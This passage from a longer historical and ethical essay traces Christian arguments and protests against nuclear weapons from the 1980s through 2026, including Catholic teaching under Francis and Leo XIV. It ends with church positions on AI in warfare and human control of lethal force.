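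Wallis and his colleagues wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, not just freeze their numbers. In 1981 Sojourners, Pax Christi USA and other Christian groups issued the New Abolitionist Covenant, which compared nuclear weapons with slavery. Many Christians had once thought slavery regrettable but permanent, and tried only to make it less cruel. The abolitionists called it a sin and wanted it ended, not gradually reduced. The Covenant argued that Christians should treat the bomb in the same way. It asked signers to pray, study, examine their own part in the arms race, and witness against it in public.

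The comparison with slavery suited evangelicals, whose forebears had led the fight against the slave trade. It also showed that an institution could disappear even after sensible people had thought it necessary for centuries. But Britain could free its slaves without becoming more vulnerable to enslavement, whereas a country that gave up nuclear weapons alone might be at the mercy of one that kept them. The history also makes it hard to settle the matter by quoting the Bible, because slaveholders could quote plenty of verses too. Both abolitionists and opponents of the bomb had to argue from the general direction of the Bible's teaching.

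### Billy Graham changes his mind

Billy Graham was the most famous evangelist in the world and a friend of several presidents. On a visit to Auschwitz in 1978, he said that the arms race would end in a disaster that would make Auschwitz look like "a minor rehearsal". In Sojourners' *Billy Graham's Conversion to Peace* (2016), Wallis recalls writing to Graham to ask whether the remark meant a change of heart. Graham replied that it did and agreed to an interview.

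Graham told Michaelson and Wallis in *A Change of Heart* that almost every foreign leader he met was pessimistic about the arms race. He said he had also returned to the Bible's teaching on peacemaking and was thinking of his fourteen grandchildren. He admitted that he had sometimes "confused the kingdom of God with the American way of life".

Graham's main argument, like Niebuhr's, started from sin. Niebuhr thought sin made it necessary to balance one power against another. Graham quoted Jeremiah on the deceitful human heart and asked what guarantee there was against another Hitler, this time with nuclear weapons. He thought nuclear war was almost certain if the arms race continued. Someone who takes sin seriously has reason to fear an enemy who faces no deterrent, but also to doubt that anyone can be trusted with nuclear weapons forever.

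Graham was not a pacifist, and he opposed unilateral disarmament. He supported the SALT II treaty as a small step and wished the negotiators were already working on "SALT X", the total destruction of nuclear arms. He recommended prayer and pressure on elected officials, not lawbreaking. His support mattered because he was hard to dismiss as a radical.

### Sider and Taylor's book

Ronald Sider and Richard Taylor, a Quaker, tried to persuade the same cautious audience in *Nuclear Holocaust and Christian Hope* (1982). Both were pacifists, but they first judged nuclear war by the just war theory that most of their readers accepted. According to Christianity Today, they thought nuclear war could meet two of the seven traditional conditions, just cause and last resort, but would fail the other five. For example, it would kill non-combatants indiscriminately and would probably destroy the free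 society it was meant to defend.

Their objections about civilians and proportion are strong. Their complaint that nobody would have time to declare a nuclear war is much weaker, since a country under attack may defend itself without a declaration. They also argued that a threat to retaliate is a threat of revenge, which just war theory forbids. A defender of deterrence would answer that the threat's purpose is to prevent an attack.

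Sider and Taylor then argued from the life of Jesus that Christians should reject all war. They proposed replacing the armed forces with "civilian-based defense", meaning mass non-cooperation with an invader. *Speak Truth to Power* had recommended much the same in 1955. In TSF Bulletin (1982), Paul Mickey, an Air Force veteran who taught at Duke Divinity School, called the plan brilliant because armies too aim to demoralise an enemy rather than kill everyone. But strikes and boycotts cannot stop a missile, and an enemy can seek concessions without invading. The Presbyterian General Assembly later judged that Americans lacked the consensus and discipline the plan required.

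### Arrested for praying

Evangelical protesters often broke the law by trespassing to pray. On 6 August 1982, the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, nine Christians entered the Michigan headquarters of Bendix, a military contractor, to pray for peace. Wallis's brother was one of them. A judge had already barred their group from entering. Sojourners' *God in Jail* reports that the judge gave first offenders four days in jail and the others seven.

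A much larger protest of this kind came the following spring. Sojourners had called Christians to Washington for Peace Pentecost, and on Monday 23 May 1983, the day after Pentecost, about 240 of them gathered in the Rotunda of the US Capitol while Congress was about to vote on funding for the MX missile. They knelt, prayed and sang hymns openly, without damaging anything, and the police arrested them for demonstrating inside the building.

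The protesters wanted to pray against the missile in the Capitol, where Congress would decide on it. Pentecost suited them because it marks the day when the Holy Spirit came upon the disciples and Peter began preaching to the crowds in Jerusalem. Acts 5 was also a closer precedent for them than for Wilmer Young at his missile base, since the apostles' offence was a religious act in a public building. But the council in Jerusalem had forbidden the apostles to teach about Jesus at all, whereas Congress had forbidden all demonstrations in the Capitol and the protesters could have prayed legally outside. Like Young, they also had to argue that a lawful protest would be too easy to ignore.

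Both houses approved the MX money that week. Two years later, about 1,300 Christians came to another Peace Pentecost. Christianity Today counted 248 arrests at six places, including the White House, the Soviet and South African embassies, and the Department of Health and Human Services. By choosing so many targets, the organisers presented nuclear weapons as one of several threats to human life and could answer critics who accused the peace movement of never protesting against Moscow.

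### Reagan's speech to the evangelicals

The NAE had kept its distance from Sojourners. The NAE's members included both traditional peace churches and believers in "peace through strength", and Cizik objected when Sojourners' publicity for a 1982 protest called it a sin to build nuclear weapons. Even so, the NAE helped to organise a conference on peacemaking in Pasadena for May 1983, with Wallis among the speakers. The organisers' brochure, *The Church & Peacemaking in the Nuclear Age*, is in the White House files at the Reagan Library, so the White House knew about the conference.

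On 8 March 1983 President Reagan addressed the NAE's convention in Orlando, Florida. He called a nuclear freeze "a very dangerous fraud" that would reward the Soviet Union for its build-up and leave it no reason to negotiate. He made Niebuhr's charge of self-righteousness in simpler language, warning his listeners against the pride of declaring themselves above the struggle and blaming both sides equally when one was "an evil empire".

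Reagan also told them about a young father who had said he would rather see his little girls die now, still believing in God, than grow up under communism and lose their faith. The audience applauded. A Christian may well think losing one's faith is worse than dying, but the father was choosing for his daughters. Michael Novak objected to pacifism on the grounds that nobody may accept suffering on behalf of other people, and his objection applies equally to the father's choice.

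Many evangelicals agreed with Reagan. Jerry Falwell, the Baptist pastor who led the Moral Majority, campaigned against the freeze that spring. Christianity Today's *Presbyterian Congressmen Fault Their Church's Foreign Policy Stands* (1985) reports that twenty of the 57 Presbyterians in Congress, most of them Republicans, complained that year that their church's positions on defence and the Soviet Union rested on misconceptions. The freeze had more support among the general public. Sojourners reports that 60 per cent of the 18 million people who voted on it in 1982 approved, and that support averaged 72 per cent in five polls in 1983. Wigg-Stevenson (2009), himself an evangelical, described mainstream American evangelicals as "notably absent" from religious opposition to the bomb.

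### A matter of confessing the faith

Sojourners had called the bomb a sin, but an evangelical who disagreed could still worship beside Wallis. Some European Protestants questioned whether Christians divided over the bomb could worship together. In June 1982 the leaders of the Reformed Alliance, an association of Calvinist churches and congregations in West Germany, declared a *status confessionis* over weapons of mass destruction. This meant that an issue on which Christians might normally differ had become a test of whether the church still confessed Christ. German Protestants had used the idea in the 1930s, when the Confessing Church rejected Nazi teaching in the Barmen Declaration.

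The Alliance drew up seven theses, each of which states a belief and then names what is incompatible with it. The central argument runs roughly like this:

1. In Christ, God has reconciled the whole world to himself, including our enemies.
2. Christians must therefore treat their enemies as people with whom God has made peace.
3. Anyone who threatens to exterminate them treats them as if this had never happened.
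4. A Christian's attitude to these weapons therefore affirms or denies the gospel itself.

The Alliance concluded that Christians must respond to nuclear weapons with "a No without any kind of Yes", and that governments should start to disarm, alone if necessary. In *NEIN*, an introduction to the English text, Herzog summarized the position as "you cannot be a Christian and support nuclear arms".

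Catholic moralists such as John Ford had asked what a bomber crew intended and whether the harm was proportionate, questions that an atheist could also discuss. The Alliance's argument means little to anyone who does not believe that God has reconciled the world. For those who believe this, the argument has an advantage over the American Catholic bishops' position because it does not depend on a government's account of its targets.

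The third step is the doubtful one, because a threat does not by itself deny the reconciliation. A Christian policeman may threaten a violent man without denying that Christ died for him. The Alliance had to show that threatening whole peoples with extermination is different in kind, and the difference is much clearer for a threat against cities than for one against a submarine.

The EKD, the main federation of West German Protestant churches, took the other side. Since 1959 it had held that a Christian could renounce nuclear weapons or, at least for the time being, help to keep the peace with them. It treated deterrence as partly a question of fact, about which believers could disagree and still share communion. The Confessing Church had faced a different problem, because the Nazis' supporters were changing what the church itself taught. The World Alliance of Reformed Churches had also faced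 a problem of this kind when its assembly declared a *status confessionis* over apartheid in August 1982, because white South African churches were using the Bible to defend segregation. The German Reformed leaders had put their theses before the same assembly, but it did not declare a *status confessionis* over nuclear weapons.

The largest Protestant church in the Netherlands had reached a similar conclusion. Its synod rejected any use of nuclear weapons in 1962, and in 1980 it rejected keeping them as well. In 1983 the World Council of Churches, which included most of the large Protestant and Orthodox churches, met in Vancouver and called the production and deployment of nuclear weapons, as well as their use, "a crime against humanity". The delegates said Christians should make clear that they were unwilling to fight in any war involving such weapons. Their statement supported soldiers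 and conscripts who refused to serve, but the Council could not bind its member churches.

The German leaders have not withdrawn their declaration. In a resolution on the war in Ukraine, the Reformed Alliance (2023) called its stance against weapons of mass destruction "highly topical", though it did not condemn all arms deliveries to Ukraine.

### The Methodist bishops and Paul Ramsey

The bishops of the United Methodist Church, one of the largest denominations in the United States, published *In Defense of Creation* in 1986. Sojourners' *'Evangelists Of Shalom'* (1986) quotes their "clear and unconditioned no" to any use of nuclear weapons. They also wrote that deterrence "must no longer receive the churches' blessing", even as a temporary measure.

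The Methodists built on the Catholic bishops' letter of 1983, which had accepted deterrence only as a step towards disarmament. Three years later, they saw more weapons and no disarmament, and concluded that "unrelenting arms escalation" had undermined the moral case for deterrence. They also called deterrence an idol, because governments used it to excuse permanent hostility and to silence dissent.

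An argument that rests on an unmet condition can lose its force if the condition is later met, and the missile treaty of December 1987 was at least a beginning toward meeting it. The bishops' charge of idolatry does not depend on such events, but it is harder to prove.

The bishops wanted a test ban, a freeze and then reductions by both sides, rather than immediate unilateral disarmament, so the United States would still have nuclear weapons for some years. Ramsey, a Methodist himself, attacked this position in *Speak Up for Just War or Pacifism* (1988). He argued that the weapons would continue to deter as long as they remained, and that the bishops owed the officers in charge of them an account of what they could rightly do. He thought the bishops should either openly become pacifists or say which uses of force were just. He also suspected them of treating the survival of the earth as the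 highest good, when Christians hope for a kingdom that no bomb can destroy.

Stanley Hauerwas, who added a pacifist epilogue, agreed with much of this. He thought Christians should refuse to kill because of Jesus, a reason that would hold even if nobody had invented the bomb. The bishops could fairly reply that people can care about the survival of creation without worshipping it, but Ramsey's complaint about the officers is harder to answer.

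Other Methodists objected on political grounds. A committee of the conservative Institute on Religion and Democracy accused the bishops of "denying the nature and the threat" of Soviet totalitarianism, according to Christianity Today's *Billy Graham’s Washington Crusade Gains the Support of Black Church Leaders* (1986).

### Were Presbyterians called to resistance?

None of these statements settled when an ordinary church member should break the law. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.), with about three million members, asked that question directly in *Presbyterians and Peacemaking: Are We Now Called to Resistance?*, a study Wilbanks and Stone (1985) wrote for a church council. They noted that Presbyterian assemblies had called for arms reductions at least twelve times since 1945, with negligible effect on American policy.

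They placed resistance between reform and revolution. A reformer thinks the government's basic policies are legitimate and tries to improve them. A revolutionary thinks the government itself has lost its right to rule. A resister accepts the government but believes that some of its basic policies are "demonic", so she refuses to cooperate with them. Resistance begins with repentance for having gone along with these policies. The study quotes Lamar Williamson, a biblical scholar who willingly paid most of his taxes, as Romans 13 requires, but withheld the part for the arms build-up. He compared withholding it to the early Christians' refusal to worship the emperor. Raymond Hunthausen had made a similar comparison.

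Sixteen Presbyterians, including Reagan's former national security adviser Robert McFarlane, complained that the study should be balanced with other views, arguing that real peace required a strong defence. The Los Angeles Times article *Presbyterian Peacemaking Is Criticized* adds that critics thought the study slanted towards pacifism.

In *Christian Obedience in a Nuclear Age* (1988), the General Assembly of the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) preferred "a stance of obedience to God" to a stance of resistance. It said that such obedience usually meant working through lawful politics, much harder than Presbyterians had yet done. It declined to make opposition to nuclear weapons part of the church's confession because church members did not agree on it. It condemned nuclear war using just war criteria, which it valued partly because they also counted outside the church, in international law.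 It called lasting reliance on deterrence morally indefensible but thought that sudden, unilateral disarmament might be dangerous.

The Assembly nevertheless accepted that God might require some members to disobey. It said they should first try the regular means of change, then act openly and without violence and accept the penalty. They could break a law that was not itself unjust to protest an unjust policy. This allowed trespass at a missile base, which Abe Fortas's view of civil disobedience did not. The Assembly also asked for a fund, paid for by voluntary gifts, to help people who lost money through acts of conscience.

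It based this on a sentence from the Westminster Confession of 1646, "God alone is Lord of the conscience". A Catholic protester had to reckon with what popes and bishops had taught, whereas a Presbyterian's elected assembly could advise her but left the decision to her. The assembly owed the same respect to a neighbour who decided to obey the law.

To keep this from becoming a private judgement, the Assembly urged congregations to form small groups for Bible study, prayer and argument, "diverse enough to include people with differing initial opinions". Unlike a Plowshares retreat, these groups would include people who had no wish to protest, so a woman who planned to enter a missile base might have to explain her plan to a retired Air Force officer.

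## The Catholic Church condemns possession of nuclear weapons, 1993–2026

Catholic leaders took longer than the Methodists and Presbyterians to turn against deterrence. John Paul II and the American bishops had accepted it as a step towards disarmament, so their successors first had to decide whether it was leading there. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons outright. Catholics who broke the law to protest nuclear weapons could then cite his condemnation, though they could not claim his support for breaking the law.

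### The American bishops check their conditions

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops reviewed its 1983 letter in *Excerpts on Building Cooperative Security Special Problems* (1993), after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and reported a disagreement over whether the letter's judgement still held. Some people thought recent cuts in weapons had kept it valid. Others wanted to abandon it because the Soviet threat had gone and the nuclear powers still seemed unwilling to disarm completely. They also asked how the United States could tell other countries to do without a weapon it called morally necessary for itself.

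The bishops still accepted nuclear deterrence conditionally, but they tightened the conditions. Eliminating nuclear weapons, they wrote, "is more than a moral ideal; it should be a policy goal". They wanted the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to stop considering them as a deterrent to non-nuclear attacks. They now called an active commitment to disarmament "the only moral basis for temporarily retaining our deterrent".

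In June 1998, 73 bishops who belonged to Pax Christi USA concluded that no such commitment existed. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the month before. The bishops took the conditions of 1983 in turn, leaving out the one about seeking superiority:

- They had accepted deterrence only as an interim policy, but the Department of Energy planned to rely on it until at least 2065 and was spending an estimated $60 billion on the laboratories and the stockpile.
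- They had accepted it only to prevent nuclear attack, but the government now also meant to deter chemical and biological weapons and to protect "vital" interests abroad.
- They had accepted it only as a step towards disarmament, but the United States, though it had scrapped some surplus weapons, intended to keep an arsenal indefinitely.

The bishops' statement called deterrence "morally abhorrent" because it had become the excuse for keeping nuclear weapons and developing them further. The signers included Raymond Hunthausen and Leroy Matthiesen, both retired by then, and John Roach, who had commissioned the 1983 letter. But the signers were a minority of the American bishops and could not speak for the conference.

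Their point about chemical and biological weapons is the hardest to answer because it rests on declared policy. Their point about disarmament is more open to dispute, because the 1983 letter had set no deadline and the United States and Russia were still dismantling weapons in 1998.

### The Vatican's case in 2014

In 2006 Pope Benedict XVI called the argument that nuclear arms bring security "completely fallacious", as the Holy See Mission to the United Nations recalls. The Holy See's diplomats went further in December 2014, in a paper for a Vienna conference on the weapons' effects on people, "Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition" (reprinted in Nebel and Reichberg, *Nuclear Deterrence*, 2015). John Paul II had required that deterrence lead to disarmament, and the diplomats wrote, "This condition has not been fulfilled — far from it." They said it was time to affirm both the immorality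 of using nuclear weapons and "the immorality of their possession".

When the condition for tolerating something fails, condemning it still requires an objection to the thing itself. Suppose a doctor lets a patient take an addictive painkiller until an operation, and thirty years later nobody has booked the operation. The permission has run out, and because the drug is dangerous, it is wrong to keep taking it. Taking vitamins after such a permission ran out would hardly matter. The popes and bishops had always seen nuclear weapons as more like the painkiller. They tolerated deterrence for the sake of something better, and when that did not arrive, their original objections applied in full again.

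The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 16,000 in 2014. *America* reported that other officials at the conference had pointed to these reductions, and a defender of deterrence could cite them as evidence that disarmament was well under way. The Vatican's diplomats, however, judged progress against the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. They noted that the nuclear powers were modernising the weapons they kept, and that the latest treaty between the United States and Russia, in 2010, had fallen far short of expectations. They also thought that deterrence had become less stable as more countries acquired the bomb.

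The diplomats' second argument did not depend on disarmament. Governments that possess nuclear weapons also prepare to use them by choosing targets, running drills, and screening the people who operate the weapons to find conscientious objectors. The diplomats therefore rejected the idea that possession could be innocent while use was a crime. John Finnis and his co-authors had said something similar about intention in 1987.

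This is the stronger argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the first. American crews were running the same drills in 1982, when John Paul called deterrence acceptable. If the drills make deterrence wrong, he was mistaken. The diplomats preferred to say that circumstances had changed. In the volume's opening essay, the philosopher Gregory Reichberg defends their conclusion and reports that they saw little break with earlier teaching. That is true of the argument about the failed condition, but much less true of the one about intention.

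The diplomats also hedged, allowing that a narrow reasoner might say possession was not evil in itself but replying that "it does come very close to being so". Tomasi (2014) was milder the next day in *Statement by the Holy See at the Vienna Conference*. He questioned the ethics of deterrence and the billions spent on it, but did not call possession immoral.

### Francis condemns "their very possession"

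In September 2017 the Holy See signed and ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Sight Magazine counts it among the first states to do so. Countries that join may not possess nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. The Vatican had no nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined, so the ratification mattered mainly as a public commitment to making possession illegal.

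Two months later, on 10 November, Francis (2017) dropped the earlier qualification in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, saying that the threat of using nuclear weapons, "as well as their very possession, is to be firmly condemned". Davenport (2017), in *Pope Condemns Having Nuclear Weapons*, reported that no pope had condemned possession so firmly before.

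Francis based his condemnation on the effects of any nuclear explosion, the risk of an accidental one, and the "mentality of fear" that the weapons serve. He also complained that they took money from the poor. He did not mention John Paul's condition or the problem of intention. His address gives a clearer verdict than the Vienna paper but a less complete argument, because a general could accept everything he said about accidents and reply that better safeguards would reduce them.

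Francis also claimed realism for his own side, seeing "a healthy realism" in the United Nations vote for the ban treaty. Reinhold Niebuhr, who had predicted in 1945 that bans would fail, might have pointed out that none of the countries voting for this one had nuclear weapons.

On 24 November 2019, Pope Francis told an audience at Hiroshima that "the possessing of nuclear weapons is immoral" and added, "We will be judged on this" (*Meeting for Peace*, Francis 2019). Vatican News (2024) describes the view that possession is wrong, even for deterrence, as a distinctive feature of Vatican diplomacy.

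### Leo XIV on war

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. It is mainly about artificial intelligence but also discusses war. In paragraph 194 Leo treats reliance on nuclear deterrence as an "erroneous belief", which keeps to Francis's position. In paragraph 192 he goes well beyond nuclear weapons, writing that people have too often used just war theory to justify any kind of war and that the theory "is now outdated", though "without prejudice to the right to self-defense in the strictest sense".

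Leo also contrasts false realism with a healthy kind in paragraphs 204–205 and 218. ICN's *Pope appeals for an end to wars and the arms race* reports that he returned to the subject at an audience in November 2026. He said the Second Vatican Council had taken human sin into account, but there was "no room for resignation, as if violence were inevitable". Unlike Niebuhr, Leo thinks people who know about sin can still build international bodies strong enough to restrain it. He repeated the Council's teaching that governments keep a right to legitimate defence, so he was not asking for unilateral disarmament.

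### What "outdated" changes

According to Aleteia's *The Pope says just war theory is over* (2026), no earlier pope had said as plainly as Pope Leo that the theory had run its course. Leo belongs to the order named after Augustine, the theologian with whom the theory is usually said to begin, so the article regards his remark as a considered judgement from inside the tradition.

Winright (2026) disagrees in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* He is a Catholic moral theologian who studied under Stanley Hauerwas and John Howard Yoder without becoming a pacifist. He points out that the Catechism's conditions for legitimate defence are the just war conditions, so a pope who retains the right to self-defence also retains them. He answers the complaint that governments abuse the theory with John Courtney Murray's argument that people who break the Ten Commandments do not make them obsolete.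 Leo also uses the criteria himself, insisting in the encyclical that force must be a last resort and that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians. Twelve days after the encyclical came out, a reporter asked him about the American and Israeli war on Iran, and he said, "In Iran, the criteria for a just war are not present." Word on Fire quotes this remark against him.

*Word on Fire* also asks what would guide a soldier if the theory were obsolete. Some Catholics would answer with pacifism, but the other possible answers are to calculate what works or to hold that morality has no place in war. It adds that Leo's general language about those who wage war blurs the difference between Russia and Ukraine, and it cites the scholar Daniel Mahoney, who calls Leo's teaching "functional pacifism".

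Anna Rowlands, a British theologian who helped to present the encyclical at the Vatican, takes a position between these. In Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026), she says the church has not refused the tradition but needs "just war theory plus". In her view the old criteria remain, but a government must do more than claim to satisfy them. It must also show, for example, who is responsible when a machine helps to choose a target, and that someone had time to think. Cardinal Michael Czerny, a senior Vatican official, sounded stricter. National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* quotes him as saying that it is "impossible to justify a war", though he upheld the right to self-defence. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a country repelling an invasion seems to be fighting a war.

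Winright and Rowlands probably have the better reading, because Leo could hardly judge the Iran war by criteria he had rejected. Opponents of nuclear weapons also have reason to want this reading to be right, because from John Ford in 1944 to the bishops in 1983, the non-pacifist case against destroying cities relied on just war rules about civilians and proportion. On this reading, "outdated" mostly means that governments no longer get the benefit of the doubt. That gives more support to a Catholic who doubts his country's next war, but adds little for someone who objects to nuclear missiles, which Francis had already condemned.

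### Seven people at Kings Bay

On 4 April 2018, five months after Francis's address, seven Catholics entered the Trident submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, carrying hammers and their own blood. They included Elizabeth McAlister, Philip Berrigan's widow, and Martha Hennessy, Dorothy Day's granddaughter. McAlister said the government had set up "a religion of nuclearism", according to The Nation's *Religious Beliefs Are Struck Down as Defense for Nuclear Protest*. Broadview quotes a comparison with the golden calf that Moses destroyed, which would make the missiles idols and damaging their shrine a religious act.

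Their lawyers tried to use that as a legal defence. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 bars the federal government from substantially burdening sincere religious practice unless it has a compelling reason and no less restrictive way to act on it. Judge Lisa Godbey Wood disallowed the defence. Democracy Now! (2019) reported that she also barred the seven from citing their religious motives at trial or arguing that they had to break the law to prevent nuclear war. Remedios reports in *Kings Bay Plowshares activists found guilty of all charges* that the jury took a little over two hours to convict them of conspiracy, trespass and two counts of damaging property. Their sentences ranged from ten to thirty-three months.

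Unlike the air-raid protesters of 1955, the defendants had church teaching behind them. Nobody could now dismiss a Catholic's belief that nuclear weapons are immoral as "private interpretation", and John Stowe, the Bishop of Lexington, Kentucky, signed a petition asking the court to drop the charges. But a sincere belief did not settle the case. The government could still win by showing that it could not run a submarine base safely while letting people in to practise their religion there, a question on which the pope's views had no bearing. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that the government had shown this.

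### Twenty-seven people at the Pentagon

On 27 March 2026, twenty-seven people, many of them Catholic Workers, walked to an entrance of the Pentagon, where they stood or knelt, sang, and prayed for peace. They were protesting against the war on Iran, not specifically against nuclear weapons, but two of the Kings Bay seven took part and one sign read "Your wars will kill us all." Police arrested all of them and charged them with interfering with agency functions.

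They planned to rely on freedom of speech and the Religious Freedom Restoration Act. The press notice *Peace Activists Arrested Praying @ Pentagon Appear in Court* (Catholic Worker, 2026) quotes Leo's praise in paragraph 211 of *Magnifica Humanitas* for peacemakers whom grace inspires to "active resistance to evil", and says that the group "did exactly this". The encyclical came out two months after the arrests, so it could support their action but had not prompted it. Leo was praising saints and forgotten peacemakers in general, so it is unclear whether he meant resistance such as kneeling at a forbidden door.

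No court decided the point. Laffin (2026) recounts in *Summary Account of the Pentagon 27 June 4th Court Hearing* that prosecutors had already dropped the case against Patrick O'Neill, the main organiser, who had suffered a stroke in May, and his wife and daughter. On 4 June they moved to dismiss the charges against the other twenty-four "without prejudice", which lets the government bring them again within five years. The defendants asked for a permanent dismissal, but Magistrate Judge Ivan Davis refused. Pentagon police waited outside the courtroom with notices banning the defendants from the Pentagon, but no defendant would take one.

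Many of the defendants had wanted a trial. Two of the judge's remarks particularly annoyed Savage, one of the twenty-four, who describes them in *Justice Denied* (2026): that the way to have a voice in government was to vote, and that a fool is someone who keeps doing the same thing and expects a different result. Savage replied that the result had changed, since police had over the years moved the Catholic Workers from the entrance to a small pen. A better answer is Thomas Merton's advice to Jim Forest not to depend on results. The judge's definition does not fit people who follow that advice when they pray at the Pentagon every week, though it does fit any of them who expect the next arrest to stop a war.

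### Must a Catholic leave the missile crew?

Under the 1983 letter, a Catholic lieutenant working in a missile silo could stand ready because the bishops accepted deterrence for the time being. Francis removed that justification when he condemned possession. Her cooperation is also very close to the wrong he condemned, since keeping missiles ready to fire is a large part of possessing them. If she accepts his judgement, she needs a very serious reason to stay.

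Someone who guards nuclear weapons might have an excuse if her country were really disarming. The Holy See wants governments to disarm together under a treaty, and somebody has to guard the weapons until they do. Similarly, a man who learns that he owns a stolen painting must give it back, but he may look after it until the owner comes. The excuse holds only while disarmament is actually happening, which is the same condition the US bishops placed on deterrence in 1983.

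She might also doubt the judgement itself. Francis's reasons included the risk of accidents and the claim that the weapons give a false sense of security, and the American bishops had taught in 1983 that Catholics may disagree with conclusions that depend on such facts. He left less room for disagreement at Hiroshima, where he called possession immoral without qualification. Even if she agrees with him, she can begin by asking for a transfer, which is legal, unlike refusing to report for duty.

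American bishops have given the lieutenant little specific guidance. Timothy Broglio, the archbishop responsible for Catholics in the US armed forces, has been quite direct about particular wars. In January 2026, when President Trump was threatening Greenland, Broglio said that for troops who might be ordered to attack it, "it would be morally acceptable to disobey that order", according to Santa Clara University's *Archbishop Broglio's Comments on Conscience Exemplify Catholic Morality*. At Easter he said that the Iran war did not meet just war standards and that Catholics in uniform need not obey every order, as the Washington Examiner's *Conservative Catholic Military Archbishop Timothy Broglio says Iran war is unjust* reports. He has spoken more generally about nuclear weapons. Christian's *Peace, disarmament begin in the heart, says Archbishop Broglio* quotes his call in August 2025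 for the "conversion of heart" that would lead to their elimination, which leaves open whether the lieutenant should report for her next shift.

The taxpayer's position has changed less. Francis made it more certain that her taxes fund a wrong, but she is no closer to that wrong than she was when Hunthausen withheld half his tax, and nobody in Rome has told Catholics to follow Hunthausen's example. A Catholic who believes that possessing the weapons is immoral has a duty to oppose them, but she still has to explain why she should trespass to do it. In November 2026 Leo told Catholics to work for peace through "constant prayer" and "consistent social and political choices", which most of them can do without breaking any law.

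## What the Christian peace traditions have said and done about AI, 2020–2026

The Catholic Workers who prayed at the Pentagon quoted *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical mostly about artificial intelligence, in their defence. Since 2020 Christians have taught, lobbied, filed shareholder proposals and written to a court about AI, mainly its use in war. There is no known case of Christians, acting as Christians, breaking the law to stop a company from developing more powerful AI.

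### Vatican teaching before Leo XIV

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the pope on bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a short list of unenforceable principles. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign it. Leaders of other religions signed it in July 2024 at a meeting in Hiroshima. The choice of city invited a comparison with the bomb, but Plowshares activists wanted General Electric to stop making nose cones for nuclear warheads, not to sign a code of ethics for making them.

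Pope Francis was firmer about weapons. He told G7 leaders in 2024 that people should never entrust a machine with the decision to take a human life, according to Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026).

In January 2025, two Vatican departments published a long note, *Antiqua et Nova*. Its central claim, as Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* summarises it, is that intelligence in the full sense includes conscience, responsibility and openness to truth, so no algorithm can replace human discernment. The case against autonomous weapons follows fairly directly. A soldier who fires has to make moral judgements about whether the man in front of him is fighting or surrendering, and whether the likely harm to others is too great. If a machine has no conscience, it cannot make these judgements or answer for them afterwards.

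This differs from the usual Christian objection to nuclear weapons, which is about whom they kill. An autonomous weapon might in principle hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier with a rifle. A defender could also argue that the commander who deploys it is responsible for what it does, as he is for a shell. That argument is reasonable when he can predict what the weapon will do, but much weaker when neither he nor the manufacturer can explain why the system targeted a particular house.

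*Antiqua et Nova* also mentions some AI researchers' fear that the technology poses an "existential risk" to humanity, and says that this danger "demands serious attention". Elsewhere it warns against idolatry, because people may look to AI for the meaning they once sought from God. Raymond Hunthausen and the Kings Bay defendants had called nuclear weapons idols. But *Antiqua et Nova* says that people who worshipped AI would be worshipping themselves, and hammering on a computer would not correct that mistake.

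### What *Magnifica Humanitas* requires

Leo repeated much of this in a May 2026 encyclical, which carries greater authority. The USCCB draws three requirements for AI in war from paragraph 200: a clear chain of responsibility must lead to a human being, people must keep control of lethal force, and countries must agree on rules that restrain the arms race and protect civilians and the infrastructure they depend on.

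The requirement of human control is stricter than it sounds. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes it as calling for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible". Suppose a system proposes 200 targets in a morning and an officer approves each one after twenty seconds. He has authorised every strike, and the chain of responsibility is clear, but his control is hardly effective because he has had no time to find out whether the system is right.

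Leo discusses researchers' responsibility in paragraph 209. Leroy Matthiesen had raised the same matter with the assemblers at Pantex, but the analysis of cooperation with evil gives different results for the two groups. The assemblers' product had no peaceful use. A researcher who improves a general-purpose model may be helping doctors, students and an air force, so her contribution to any one killing is usually remote. It becomes much closer if she adapts the model to pick targets.

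Paragraph 213 contains the phrase "small and steadfast acts of fidelity", which Thomas Merton might have used with Jim Forest. It suits a researcher who has little hope of changing her industry. The phrase could cover anything from prayer to resigning on principle, and it neither recommends nor excludes lawbreaking.

### "Disarming" AI

When Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May, he said that AI "needs to be disarmed". The text of his address in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (Holy See Press Office, 2026) shows that he chose the word to get attention. He recalled the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament and said that AI must "in a similar sense" be "freed from logics that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death".

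Leo next compared AI to nuclear energy, which "must be at the service of all". Francis had condemned even possessing nuclear weapons, but Leo did not extend that condemnation to powerful AI. The Church wants governments to abolish nuclear weapons but has never asked them to close every reactor. In Leo's comparison, AI in general corresponds to nuclear energy, and autonomous weapons are the closest thing to the bomb.

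He also told his audience not to fear AI and said, "Disarming, however, is not enough. We must build." His model is Nehemiah, who in the Bible gathers the people of Jerusalem to rebuild their ruined walls. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope’s Historic Encyclical* (2026) explains that the encyclical contrasts this patient, shared work with the Tower of Babel and promises a better result, even if the building is slower.

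So disarming AI does not mean stopping its development, although Leo is open to delay. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, points out that Leo was talking about a pause long before it became a public controversy that September. Later that month, Leo told reporters on his plane that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*).

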